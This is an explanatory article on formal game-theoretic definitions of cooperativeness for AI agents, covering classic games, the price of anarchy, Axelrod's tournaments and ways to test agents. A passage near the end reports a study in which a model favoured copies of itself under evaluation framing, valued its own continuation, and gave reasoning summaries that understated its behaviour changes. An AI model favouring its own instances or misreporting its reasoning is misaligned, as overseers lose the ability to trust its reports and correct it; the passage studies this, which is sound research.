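# Formal game-theoretic definitions of cooperativeness for artificial agents

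## Games, payoffs and the basic terms

In everyday speech, cooperativeness is a willingness to work with others toward results that suit everyone involved. Researchers who build artificial agents, meaning software that chooses and takes actions on its own, want a definition exact enough to program or test. Many of them look for it in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the subject in 1944. Researchers have since used it to produce several conflicting formal definitions of a cooperative agent.

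The disagreement matters in practice because agents now bargain on behalf of people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, with no human approving any step. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when a small model acted for the seller and $65 when a stronger model did. Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

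In September 2026 Anthropic ran a follow-up experiment with books, *Project Swap* (2026). Agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better for their owners, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners ranked lower so that every participant would get one, which benefited the other participants but may have pleased the owners less. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, relays a Financial Times story that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side's interests.

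A developer who wants cooperative agents, or a regulator who wants to require them, has to say what to test for. Counting concessions would reward the generous book traders, but also an agent that gives its client's money away. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field around situations where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The field's central case has several principals (the people or organisations that agents act for) whose preferences all count. Turning "improve" and "joint welfare" into a test requires terms from game theory.

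### Players, payoffs and policies

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every outcome. Suppose the seller of the folding bike would accept anything above $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80 (both figures are invented). A sale at $65 then gives the seller a payoff of 35 and the buyer 15. A sale at $38 gives them 8 and 42, and no sale gives each of them 0. Both prefer either sale to none, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one.

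This is a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Dafoe and colleagues place such games between games of pure common interest, where whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too, and games of pure conflict, where one player's gain always comes with another's loss. Pure conflict, as in chess and poker, is relatively rare. If two players have two actions each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of training environments for learning agents, is motivated by mixed-motive settings such as supply chains, joint ventures and licensing arrangements.

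A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability distribution over its actions, after every history it may observe. Textbooks usually call this a strategy. When the players move once and at the same time, there is no history, so a policy is just an action or a probability distribution over actions.

Many economists use "utility" for whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to bring about, a convention that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* credits to Paul Samuelson. Under this convention, nobody can act against their own payoff, and if an agent makes a costly concession, the analyst must have written down the wrong numbers. This is reasonable in economics, but it leaves no room to ask whether an agent gave something up for others. It therefore helps to distinguish payoff from objective. The payoff is the number the game assigns to a player for an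 outcome, such as the value of a deal to the client. The objective is the quantity the agent acts to maximise. A designer can deliberately make the two differ by having the agent count other players' payoffs as well. They can also differ because the agent doesn't fully know its owner's preferences. In the book experiment, Anthropic found that after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would match on half.

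### Four games

Four small games recur in the literature on cooperation, and each distinguishes ideas that the others conflate. In each game, two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff given the other players' policies. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore Row's best response either way, and the same holds for Column. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

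Both players would nonetheless prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, relative to a stated baseline. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement because each player gains 2, but moving from (3, 3) to (5, 0) is not, because Column loses 3. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. In this game it contains (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 5). An agent that exploits a trusting partner therefore also reaches the frontier, so reaching it is poor evidence of cooperativeness by itself.

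**Stag Hunt**

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Row hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Row hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, two players can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 from hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 from hunting stag alone. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both players prefer the first. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability q, Row expects 4q from stag and gets 3 from hare, so stag is better for Row only when q is above three quarters. A player who hunts hare gains nothing at the partner's expense and may just doubt that the partner will hunt stag, so an observer who sees only the action cannot tell whether the player is selfish or lacks trust.

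**Chicken**

| | Column swerves | Column drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Row drives straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each driver's best response is to do the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two equilibria without randomising, in which one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other goes straight and gets 5. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/3, so they crash with probability 4/9 and each expects a payoff of about 1.67. Chicken is well suited to studying exploitability, which is how much a partner can gain at an agent's expense by taking advantage of its policy. If an agent always swerves, a partner who switches from swerving to going straight raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the agent's from 3 to 1. An agent that never swerves can't be exploited in this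 way, but it crashes whenever it meets another agent with the same policy.

**Bach or Stravinsky**

| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row picks Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Mixed Motive Settings* uses a similar game, in which two friends who cannot communicate want to meet in town but prefer different places. Both ways of meeting are equilibria, and both lie on the Pareto frontier. Neither action is the cooperative one, so a definition that counts cooperative moves doesn't work here. Suppose meeting is worth 2 to the player who prefers the place and 1 to the other, and failing to meet is worth 0. In the equilibrium where the players randomise independently, each goes to their own favourite with probability two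 thirds. They then meet with probability 4/9, and each expects about 0.67, less than the 1 a player gets from meeting at the other's favourite. If a coin toss that both can see decides the place, each expects 1.5.

### Welfare functions and the price of anarchy

Researchers compare outcomes using a welfare function, a rule that combines all the players' payoffs into one number, usually their sum. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the sum is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one player exploits the other, and 2 for mutual defection. Other welfare functions take the smallest payoff or multiply the payoffs.

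How two outcomes compare can depend on the rule used to combine the players' payoffs. In Chicken, the sum is 6 whether both drivers swerve or one bullies the other into swerving. The smallest payoff, however, is 3 when both swerve and 1 when only one does, and the products are 9 and 5. A regulator who scored agents by total payoff would therefore rate the two outcomes equally, even though one involves bullying.

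The price of anarchy is the highest welfare a game allows divided by the welfare of its worst Nash equilibrium. It measures how much self-interested play can reduce welfare. The price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead of the worst. With welfare defined as the sum of the players' payoffs, the four games compare as follows.

| Game | Highest total | Total in worst equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
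|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Chicken | 6 | 3.33 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 1 |

In Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, the worst equilibrium is the one in which both players randomise. If these equilibria are excluded, the price of anarchy in both games falls to 1, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret unless the class of allowed policies is also stated.

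The price of anarchy is not always high. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) studies two selfish agents acting on a network of points and links. Across three densities of opportunities to cooperate, the average price of anarchy was between 1.03 and 1.05, counting only cases with more than one equilibrium. An agent tested in such an environment can barely improve the group's total by being cooperative, so a good total would be little evidence of a cooperative disposition.

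*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, describes mixed-motive games as those in which equilibrium systematically diverges from the highest total payoff. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but each of the other three games has an equilibrium that attains the highest total (see the last column of the table). The difficulty in those games is reaching that equilibrium, or agreeing which of two it should be. A definition of cooperativeness based only on the Prisoner's Dilemma will tend to equate cooperation with sacrifice, although cooperating in the Stag Hunt requires no sacrifice.

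### Repeated games and the discount factor

Most real interactions are repeated. In repeated games between the same players, a policy can depend on past behaviour, so the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has two deterministic policies for one round, 32 for two rounds and over two million for three.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next round counts relative to the current one. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3δ now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that it makes little mathematical difference whether δ stands for impatience or for the probability that the game continues for another round.

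Suppose Column follows the Grim policy, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. If Row always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round, for a total value of 3/(1 − δ). If Row always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so a self-interested Row defects. The same agent with the same objective can therefore look cooperative or uncooperative depending on how long it expects the relationship to last.

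If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it because their choices cannot affect any later round. Their choices in the next-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People seldom play this way. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds of such a game, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, described Grim and pointed out that it is an equilibrium policy when the game has no fixed end.

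The endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has very many equilibria. The folk theorem shows that they include ones in which the players cooperate in any fraction of rounds, from none to all. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how cooperative two agents are from the fact that they are in equilibrium. Repetition also lets players take turns. In Bach or Stravinsky, alternating between concerts gives each player an average payoff of 1.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, alternating who exploits whom gives each player an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

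### Rescaling payoffs

The numbers in these tables are partly arbitrary. If only the order of outcomes matters, any numbers in the same order will do. Once players randomise or discount, the sizes of the gaps matter too, but multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant still leaves that player's preferences unchanged. Best responses, Nash equilibria and Pareto improvements also stay the same, since finding them only requires comparing each player's payoffs with that same player's other payoffs.

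Total payoffs depend on how each player's payoffs are scaled. If Row's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are multiplied by 10, which only changes their units, mutual cooperation totals 33 and the outcome in which Row exploits Column totals 50. A test based on the sum would then rank exploitation above mutual cooperation. Adding 10 to every payoff in the original table lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to about 1.18, though no player has any reason to act differently. The effect of an altruism weight, the factor α by which an agent multiplies another player's payoff before adding it to its own, also depends on the units of the two players' payoffs.

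## Cooperative policies, cooperative objectives and cooperative outcomes

Researchers who call an agent cooperative may mean that its policy is to make cooperative moves, that its objective includes how others fare, or that it and its partners reach a good joint outcome. Sometimes they mean several of these at once. In *Cooperative AI*, C Tilli (2024) lists six differing descriptions of the field and prefers to define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. A wholly selfish agent could satisfy this definition. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course unit *Cooperative Agents* treats the formal definition of cooperativeness as an open research question.

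### Three cases

Suppose a selfish agent, Row, plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Row gets 3/(1 − δ) by always cooperating and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) by always defecting, so cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives the threshold of 1/2 mentioned earlier. The threshold is the same if Row defects later, because the earlier rounds are unchanged and Row can get at most 1 in each round after its first defection. When δ is at least 1/2, no policy does better against Grim than cooperating in every round. Row can therefore cooperate throughout and help produce the highest total payoff the game allows, even though it gives no weight to its partner's payoff. It would defect if it learned that the current round was the last.

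Two agents who care only about each other's payoffs can fail to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky. If Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky, each may go to the other's favourite, and both get 0. This is not an equilibrium, since either agent could have raised the other's payoff by switching, but they choose at the same time and cannot know who should switch. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each goes to the other's favourite with probability two thirds, and they do no better than two selfish players who randomise. An altruism weight of 1, which makes an agent count both payoffs equally, also gives it no reason to pick one concert over the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, two agents who care only about each other always cooperate, because cooperating raises the partner's payoff by 3 or 4, depending on what the partner does.

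An agent that tosses a coin in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't pursuing any objective, and its policy ignores its partner. Two such agents still both cooperate in a quarter of rounds. Each averages 2.25 points per round, compared with 1 for two selfish agents who always defect. A test based on average payoffs would therefore rate the coin-tossers as the more cooperative pair.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but self-interest favours defecting, and told each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot play the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. GPT-4o's cooperation rate was partly a sign of incompetence, because it sometimes identified the best action correctly in its written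 reasoning but then submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable".

### Deciding which actions are cooperative

Calling a policy cooperative requires first deciding which actions count as cooperating. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) gives conditions for labelling a pair of actions C and D. Players must get more when both choose C than when both choose D, and a player who chooses C must do at least as well against C as against D. The usual labels in the Prisoner's Dilemma meet both conditions. In Bach or Stravinsky, the first condition fails if C means going to the partner's favourite concert and D means going to one's own, because the players miss each other and get 0 whether both choose C or both choose D.

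*Translucent Players* (2014) defines cooperation as playing one's part in the combination of actions that maximises welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. This definition requires a single best combination, so it doesn't apply to Chicken, where three of the four outcomes tie for the highest total. Whether an action counts as cooperative also depends on the units of the payoffs. If Row's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are multiplied by 10, the highest total comes from Row exploiting Column. Column does worse in that outcome than under mutual defection, so the game no longer meets the paper's definition of a social dilemma.

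In longer games, most behaviour falls between pure cooperation and pure defection. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) therefore scores policies on a continuous scale, such as aggressiveness, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) sorts strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance, then scores an agent by the share of agents in its group that play jointly cooperative strategies. This avoids comparing one player's welfare with another's, but the score depends on how the researchers sorted the strategies, and an agent can lose points because of what its partners do.

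### Cooperation and altruism in biology

Biologists need definitions that also apply to organisms without motives, such as bacteria. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) classify behaviours by their effects on individuals' lifetime number of surviving offspring. A behaviour is altruistic if it lowers this number for the individual that performs it and raises it for another, and mutually beneficial if it raises the number for both.

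Under one definition from evolutionary biology, behaviour is cooperative if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes incidental benefits. Dung beetles benefit from elephant dung, for example, but elephants would produce it anyway. Two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste aren't cooperating either, unless one has evolved to produce more waste because feeding the other brings a return. To apply this definition to a trained AI agent, we would need to know whether training reinforced a behaviour because of its effect on partners, which we could not determine from a log of the agent's actions.

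By these definitions, reciprocity is cooperation but not altruism. An animal that helps a partner who will later return the favour is worse off at first but better off over its lifetime, much as the selfish agent facing Grim gives up 2 in the current round to keep getting 3 later. West and colleagues therefore consider the biologist Robert Trivers's term for such exchanges, "reciprocal altruism", a misnomer.

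Other biologists measure an altruist's loss of fitness relative to the other members of the group. West and colleagues illustrate the difference with pairs of individuals who each start with a fitness of 1. Suppose cooperating uses up 1 unit of the cooperator's fitness and produces 3 units, which the pair shares equally.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness from cooperating | 3 | 1.5 |
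| Fitness from defecting | 2.5 | 1 |

Suppose cooperating leaves an individual better off whatever its partner does, but a cooperator paired with a defector gets 1.5 while the defector gets 2.5. David Sloan Wilson and colleagues call such behaviour "weakly altruistic", because the cooperator does worse than others in its group. West and colleagues compare the cooperator's payoff with what it would have got by defecting, so they classify the behaviour as mutually beneficial.

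The choice of comparison affects predictions about evolution. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review, explains that weak altruism can evolve in groups that form at random, but strong altruism, which leaves the individual worse off than if it had not helped, requires altruists to meet each other more often than they would by chance. In *What is altruism?* (2004), Benjamin Kerr, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Marcus Feldman trace the disagreement among biologists to the choices of who has to receive the benefit and how to assess the cost. The same choices arise in testing AI agents. In the game above, a developer who tested for generosity by checking whether an agent ended up with less than its partner would mistake self-interest for generosity.

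None of this concerns what an individual wants. In *Altruism*, Clavien and Chapuisat distinguish reproductive altruism, which concerns the results of helping, from psychological altruism, which concerns the helper's motives. The agents who miss each other at the concert are altruists only in the psychological sense.

### The case for judging outcomes

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes a research programme that leaves agents' objectives mostly unchanged and looks for conditions under which self-interested agents reach good outcomes. It begins with an example where nearly perfect objectives lead to disaster. Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels, and people care only about its quality. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing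 the lower level, or 2 each if they choose the same level.

If both agents choose quality 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and its partner gets 6. The partner would then do better at 5, and the undercutting continues until they reach the only equilibrium, where both choose 0 and get 2 each. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the range of quality, but the result stays the same. Making each agent's objective almost match what people want is therefore not enough to guarantee a good outcome.

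One remedy is to repeat the game and threaten to punish defection, as Grim does. Another is disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, each verifying the other's last step before taking its own. AI agents may also be able to read each other's code, in which case each designer could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither designer gains by submitting something else, since the other designer's program would then defect. This is fragile, though, because two programs that differ in some irrelevant detail will defect against each other.

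A more robust program, called εGroundedFairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's action. When it plays a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, and the chain averages about a hundred programs. Eventually one cooperates outright, and every program above it in the chain does the same. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, both designers get 3. A designer who instead submitted a program that always defects would get 5 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise, or 1.04 on average.

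A selfish agent can have a reason to cooperate if it might be in a simulation. Suppose one agent can send $10 to another, the money triples on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver would normally keep all $30. But if the receiver might be a simulation that the sender is running to decide whether to trust the real receiver, returning some money could persuade the sender to send the real $10.

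Tewolde and colleagues prove a general result along these lines. Take any Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game and any combination of actions that every player prefers to it. Several additions to the game make the better payoffs achievable in equilibrium:

- repeated play with the same partner, if the game is likely enough to continue
- repeated play with changing partners whose full records are visible, under the same condition
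- a mediator to whom players can hand over their decision
- binding contracts that specify payments between the players

The proofs use an adapted version of the Grim strategy, in which everyone plays the better combination but returns to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Universal defection also remained an equilibrium in the social dilemmas tested.

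Their experiments also show that changing the rules of a game can greatly change the models' payoffs even when the instructions stay the same. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 in the unmodified games, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts. They averaged only 0.23 when partners changed and records covered just the last three rounds, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that such records are enough to sustain cooperation in these games.

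There is a practical argument for this approach. As the Cooperative AI Foundation points out in its course, most people would rather have an assistant that negotiates good deals for them than one that always puts the common good first. If so, many deployed agents will put their owners' interests first, and it makes sense to ask what arrangements would let such agents do well together. This is a good reason for a marketplace designer to judge outcomes, but a weaker reason to judge an individual agent by them, since a model that scores well under contracts may defect once the contracts are gone.

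Conitzer and Oesterheld also acknowledge that their remedies often leave many equilibria, and each agent may play a strategy from a different one. In experiments with repeated games and with games between programs, standard learning algorithms have tended to settle on mutual defection even though better equilibria were available.

### What an observer needs to see

To judge an outcome, an observer needs the players' payoffs and something to compare them with, such as a baseline or a welfare function, but does not need the agents' code or reasoning. If the agents randomise, the observer also needs enough plays to average out luck.

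A single play is not enough to judge a policy, because a policy includes what the agent would do in situations that never came up. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might have to choose after any of 349,525 possible histories, and a single play reaches only ten of them. Two agents that cooperate throughout might be following Grim, unconditional cooperation or tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move. To tell these apart, a tester has to pair the agent with a partner that defects on purpose and observe what the agent does afterwards.

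Objectives are harder to identify because agents with different objectives can follow the same policy. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, suggest changing the situation so that an agent that helps because it gains from helping would act differently from one that values the other agent's success for its own sake. They tested three models this way in a simulated economy where every model instance must pay 10 credits a round to keep running. Each model chose between packages that gave credits or tasks to itself and to another instance.

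In the baseline condition, the model was told that the other instance would not learn of its choice. In a second condition, future partners would see a record of the model's choices. A model that helps only for its reputation should help more when its choices are public. GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became more generous with credits and desirable tasks, which suggests that part of their cooperation was instrumental. Claude Fable 5.1 changed little. Even in private, it valued a credit for almost any other instance as much as a credit for itself.

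Another comparison changed only the name the prompt gave to the other instance, a duplicate with the same context. Some runs called it a "continuation" of the model and others called it a "fork". GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to get 10,000 extra credits for a continuation, but almost never for a fork. Helping either one had the same instrumental value, so Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that the model cared more about an instance it regarded as close to itself.

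The comparison of private and public choices assumes that publicity changes only how much the model stands to gain by helping. The inference would fail if the model instead took publicity as a hint that the testers wanted generosity. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour can change dramatically with the framing of the task, so the results may not carry over to other settings. Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models when the prompt described the exercise as an evaluation scored by average credits over many runs. The models' stated reasons were also incomplete. The summaries of GPT Sol 5.6's reasoning understated several of its changes in behaviour or left them out almost entirely.

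## Axelrod's four properties: nice, provocable, forgiving and clear

Because motives are hard to infer, one long-standing approach ignores them and defines cooperativeness by how a policy responds to its partner's moves. The best-known version comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes two computer tournaments he ran of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the properties he thought explained why one program won both.

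### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and received 14. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. The payoffs were the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above, so two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each per match and two that always defected would get 200. He ran the round robin five times and ranked the programs by average score.

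Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points. Submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. The eight programs that were never the first to defect before the last couple of rounds took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Each of the top eight played eight of its fifteen matches against programs from that group, including a copy of itself, and scored about 600 points in each, so their success owed a good deal to how many of them had entered.

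Axelrod sent his analysis to the contestants in a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries. This time they knew only that each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, so they could not plan to defect in a known final round. Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. The rules allowed anyone to submit tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and he won again. He averaged 434.7 points per match against 433.9 for the runner-up, where unbroken cooperation would have given 453. Programs that were never the first to defect made up 39 of the 62 entries. They took fourteen of the top fifteen places and one of the bottom fifteen.

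Tit for tat's win in Axelrod's second tournament was partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won another 31%. Nobody can rerun the first tournament, because its code is lost.

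Tit for tat won on total points without outscoring any partner in a match. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can never exploit a partner more often than the partner exploits it.

### The properties as conditions on a policy

Axelrod attributes this success to tit for tat being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". Summaries of his work vary, and Knight and colleagues list five properties, including a lack of envy. To test an agent for these properties, we must restate each one as a condition on what the agent does after a given history.

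Being nice means "never being the first to defect". Formally, a nice agent defects with probability zero after any history in which neither player has defected.

Axelrod uses two standards for provocability. A program is retaliatory if it defects immediately after an "uncalled for" defection by its partner, and provocable if it has some chance of defecting at some later point. The second standard is of little use in a test, since a policy that answered one defection in a hundred would meet it. Axelrod admits that he has not defined "uncalled for" precisely, but the clearest case is a defection that breaks a run of mutual cooperation. The condition then requires the agent to defect with high probability in the round after an unprovoked defection.

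Suppose an agent always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and defects with probability p after its partner defects. A partner who defects once gains 2 immediately. If it cooperates in the next round, it has probability p of getting 0 instead of 3, an expected loss of 3pδ after discounting. The partner therefore gains nothing by defecting if pδ is at least 2/3. When δ is 0.9, the agent has to retaliate against about three in four defections to deter them. Tit for tat retaliates every time, so it deters defection whenever δ is at least 2/3, the threshold Axelrod proves for these payoffs.

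Axelrod informally describes forgiveness as a program's "propensity to cooperate in the moves after the other player has defected". Taken literally, this definition makes unconditional cooperation the most forgiving policy. Rapoport and Albert Chammah had earlier used a narrower definition, the probability of cooperating immediately after being exploited, under which tit for tat has zero forgiveness. A condition closer to Axelrod's use of the word is that the agent cooperates with high probability once its partner has gone back to cooperating for a few rounds, though tit for tat needs only one round.

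Two agents can both meet this condition and still never recover, because each may be waiting for the other to cooperate first. Johann Joss submitted a version of tit for tat that defected 10% of the time after its partner cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, it first did this in round 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. After it did this again in round 25, both defected in every round until the end. They finished with 236 and 241 points out of a possible 600 or so.

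More forgiveness would have helped in that match, but the best amount depends on the other programs. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second, where some programs tested whether their partners could be exploited, it came 24th.

Axelrod wrote that clarity makes tit for tat "intelligible to the other player". An agent is clear in this sense if, after a modest number of rounds, its partner can predict how it will respond to each move the partner might make. Whether the partner can do this depends on the partner's ability to learn as well as on the agent's policy. Program length, a crude measure of simplicity, had no significant relation to success in either of Axelrod's tournaments.

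Better evidence comes from an entry by Leslie Downing. The program estimated how often a partner cooperated after the program itself had cooperated and after it had defected, then chose the moves with the highest estimated long-run score. It initially assumed that partners would not respond to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Against tit for tat and the runner-up, it soon learned that cooperating earned more points, and each of them scored about 600. The other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309 against it. One of them, Grim, is as simple as tit for tat but never cooperated again after Downing's opening defection. Being easy to describe is therefore not enough, because a partner also needs a chance to use what it has learned.

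### Four policies compared

The conditions separate four familiar policies as follows.

| Policy | Nice | Provocable | Forgiving | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tit for tat | Yes | Yes | Yes, after one cooperative move | Yes |
| Grim | Yes | Yes | No | Only to a partner that has set it off |
| Random (a coin toss each round) | No | No | No | Its moves are unpredictable |

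To test whether an agent responds to defection, a tester should compare how often it defects after its partner defects with how often it defects after its partner cooperates. An agent that plays randomly defects half the time in both cases, so the first rate alone would make it look responsive. If a partner works out that an agent plays randomly or always cooperates, it does best by always defecting. Clarity therefore encourages cooperation only if the agent is also provocable.

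Counting the conditions an agent meets would not give a sensible score. Unconditional cooperation meets three of the four, more than Grim does, but it is the most exploitable policy in the table.

### Estimating the conditions from records of play

A tester can check niceness in ordinary records by looking at the rounds before the partner's first defection. A single defection by the agent in those rounds shows that it is not nice. If the agent never defects in 300 such rounds, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of unprovoked defection is below 1%, provided that the rate is constant, which it may not be. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the second tournament's top fifteen that was not nice, was written to defect in round 37 to test whether defection would go unpunished, so a tester who stopped at round 36 could have missed it.

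Testing whether an agent is provocable usually requires a staged defection, because nobody defects when two nice programs meet, as they did in 741 of the second tournament's 1,953 pairings of different programs. David Gladstein's entry, which Axelrod calls TESTER, staged its own defections. It defected in the first round, and if its partner ever retaliated, it cooperated once to make up and then played tit for tat. Otherwise it cooperated twice and then began defecting every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliated, because TESTER never defected twice in a row. An evaluator therefore has to try several patterns of defection before concluding that an agent can't be provoked.

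To measure forgiveness, the tester defects, goes back to cooperating and counts the rounds until the agent cooperates again. Records of ordinary matches can be misleading. Tit for tat defected in every round after the 25th in its match with Joss's program, but Joss's program never cooperated in those rounds, so they don't show that tit for tat is unforgiving. Grim never cooperates again after a defection, so each trial needs a new match.

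To measure clarity, the tester can pair the agent with a learning program like Downing's and count the rounds the program takes to find its best response to the agent. The count means little unless the tester also names the program.

### Games without labelled moves

All four properties assume that someone has labelled the moves "cooperate" and "defect". Bach or Stravinsky has no such moves, and in larger games a single action rarely fits either label. One solution is to use only small games where the researchers know which move is cooperative, as CoopEval did with language models in 2026. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, instead tried to build an agent that learns what counts as cooperation and defection in a given game.

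Their main example is the Coin game, in which two players move around a five-by-five board where coins in each player's colour appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone, which is a policy rather than a single move, since a step to the left could be part of either cooperating or defecting.

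The agent works in four steps:

1. Before the match, it learns two policies by playing against copies of itself. For the cooperative policy, each player's reward in training is the sum of both players' points. For the selfish policy, it is the player's own points.
2. During the match, it estimates how much the partner gained by each move, counting later effects, compared with the move the cooperative policy would have made.
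3. It keeps a running total of these gains and follows the cooperative policy while the total stays below a threshold.
4. If the total passes the threshold, it simulates the game to find the shortest spell of selfish play that would cost the partner more than it had gained. It plays selfishly for that long, resets the total to zero and goes back to cooperating.

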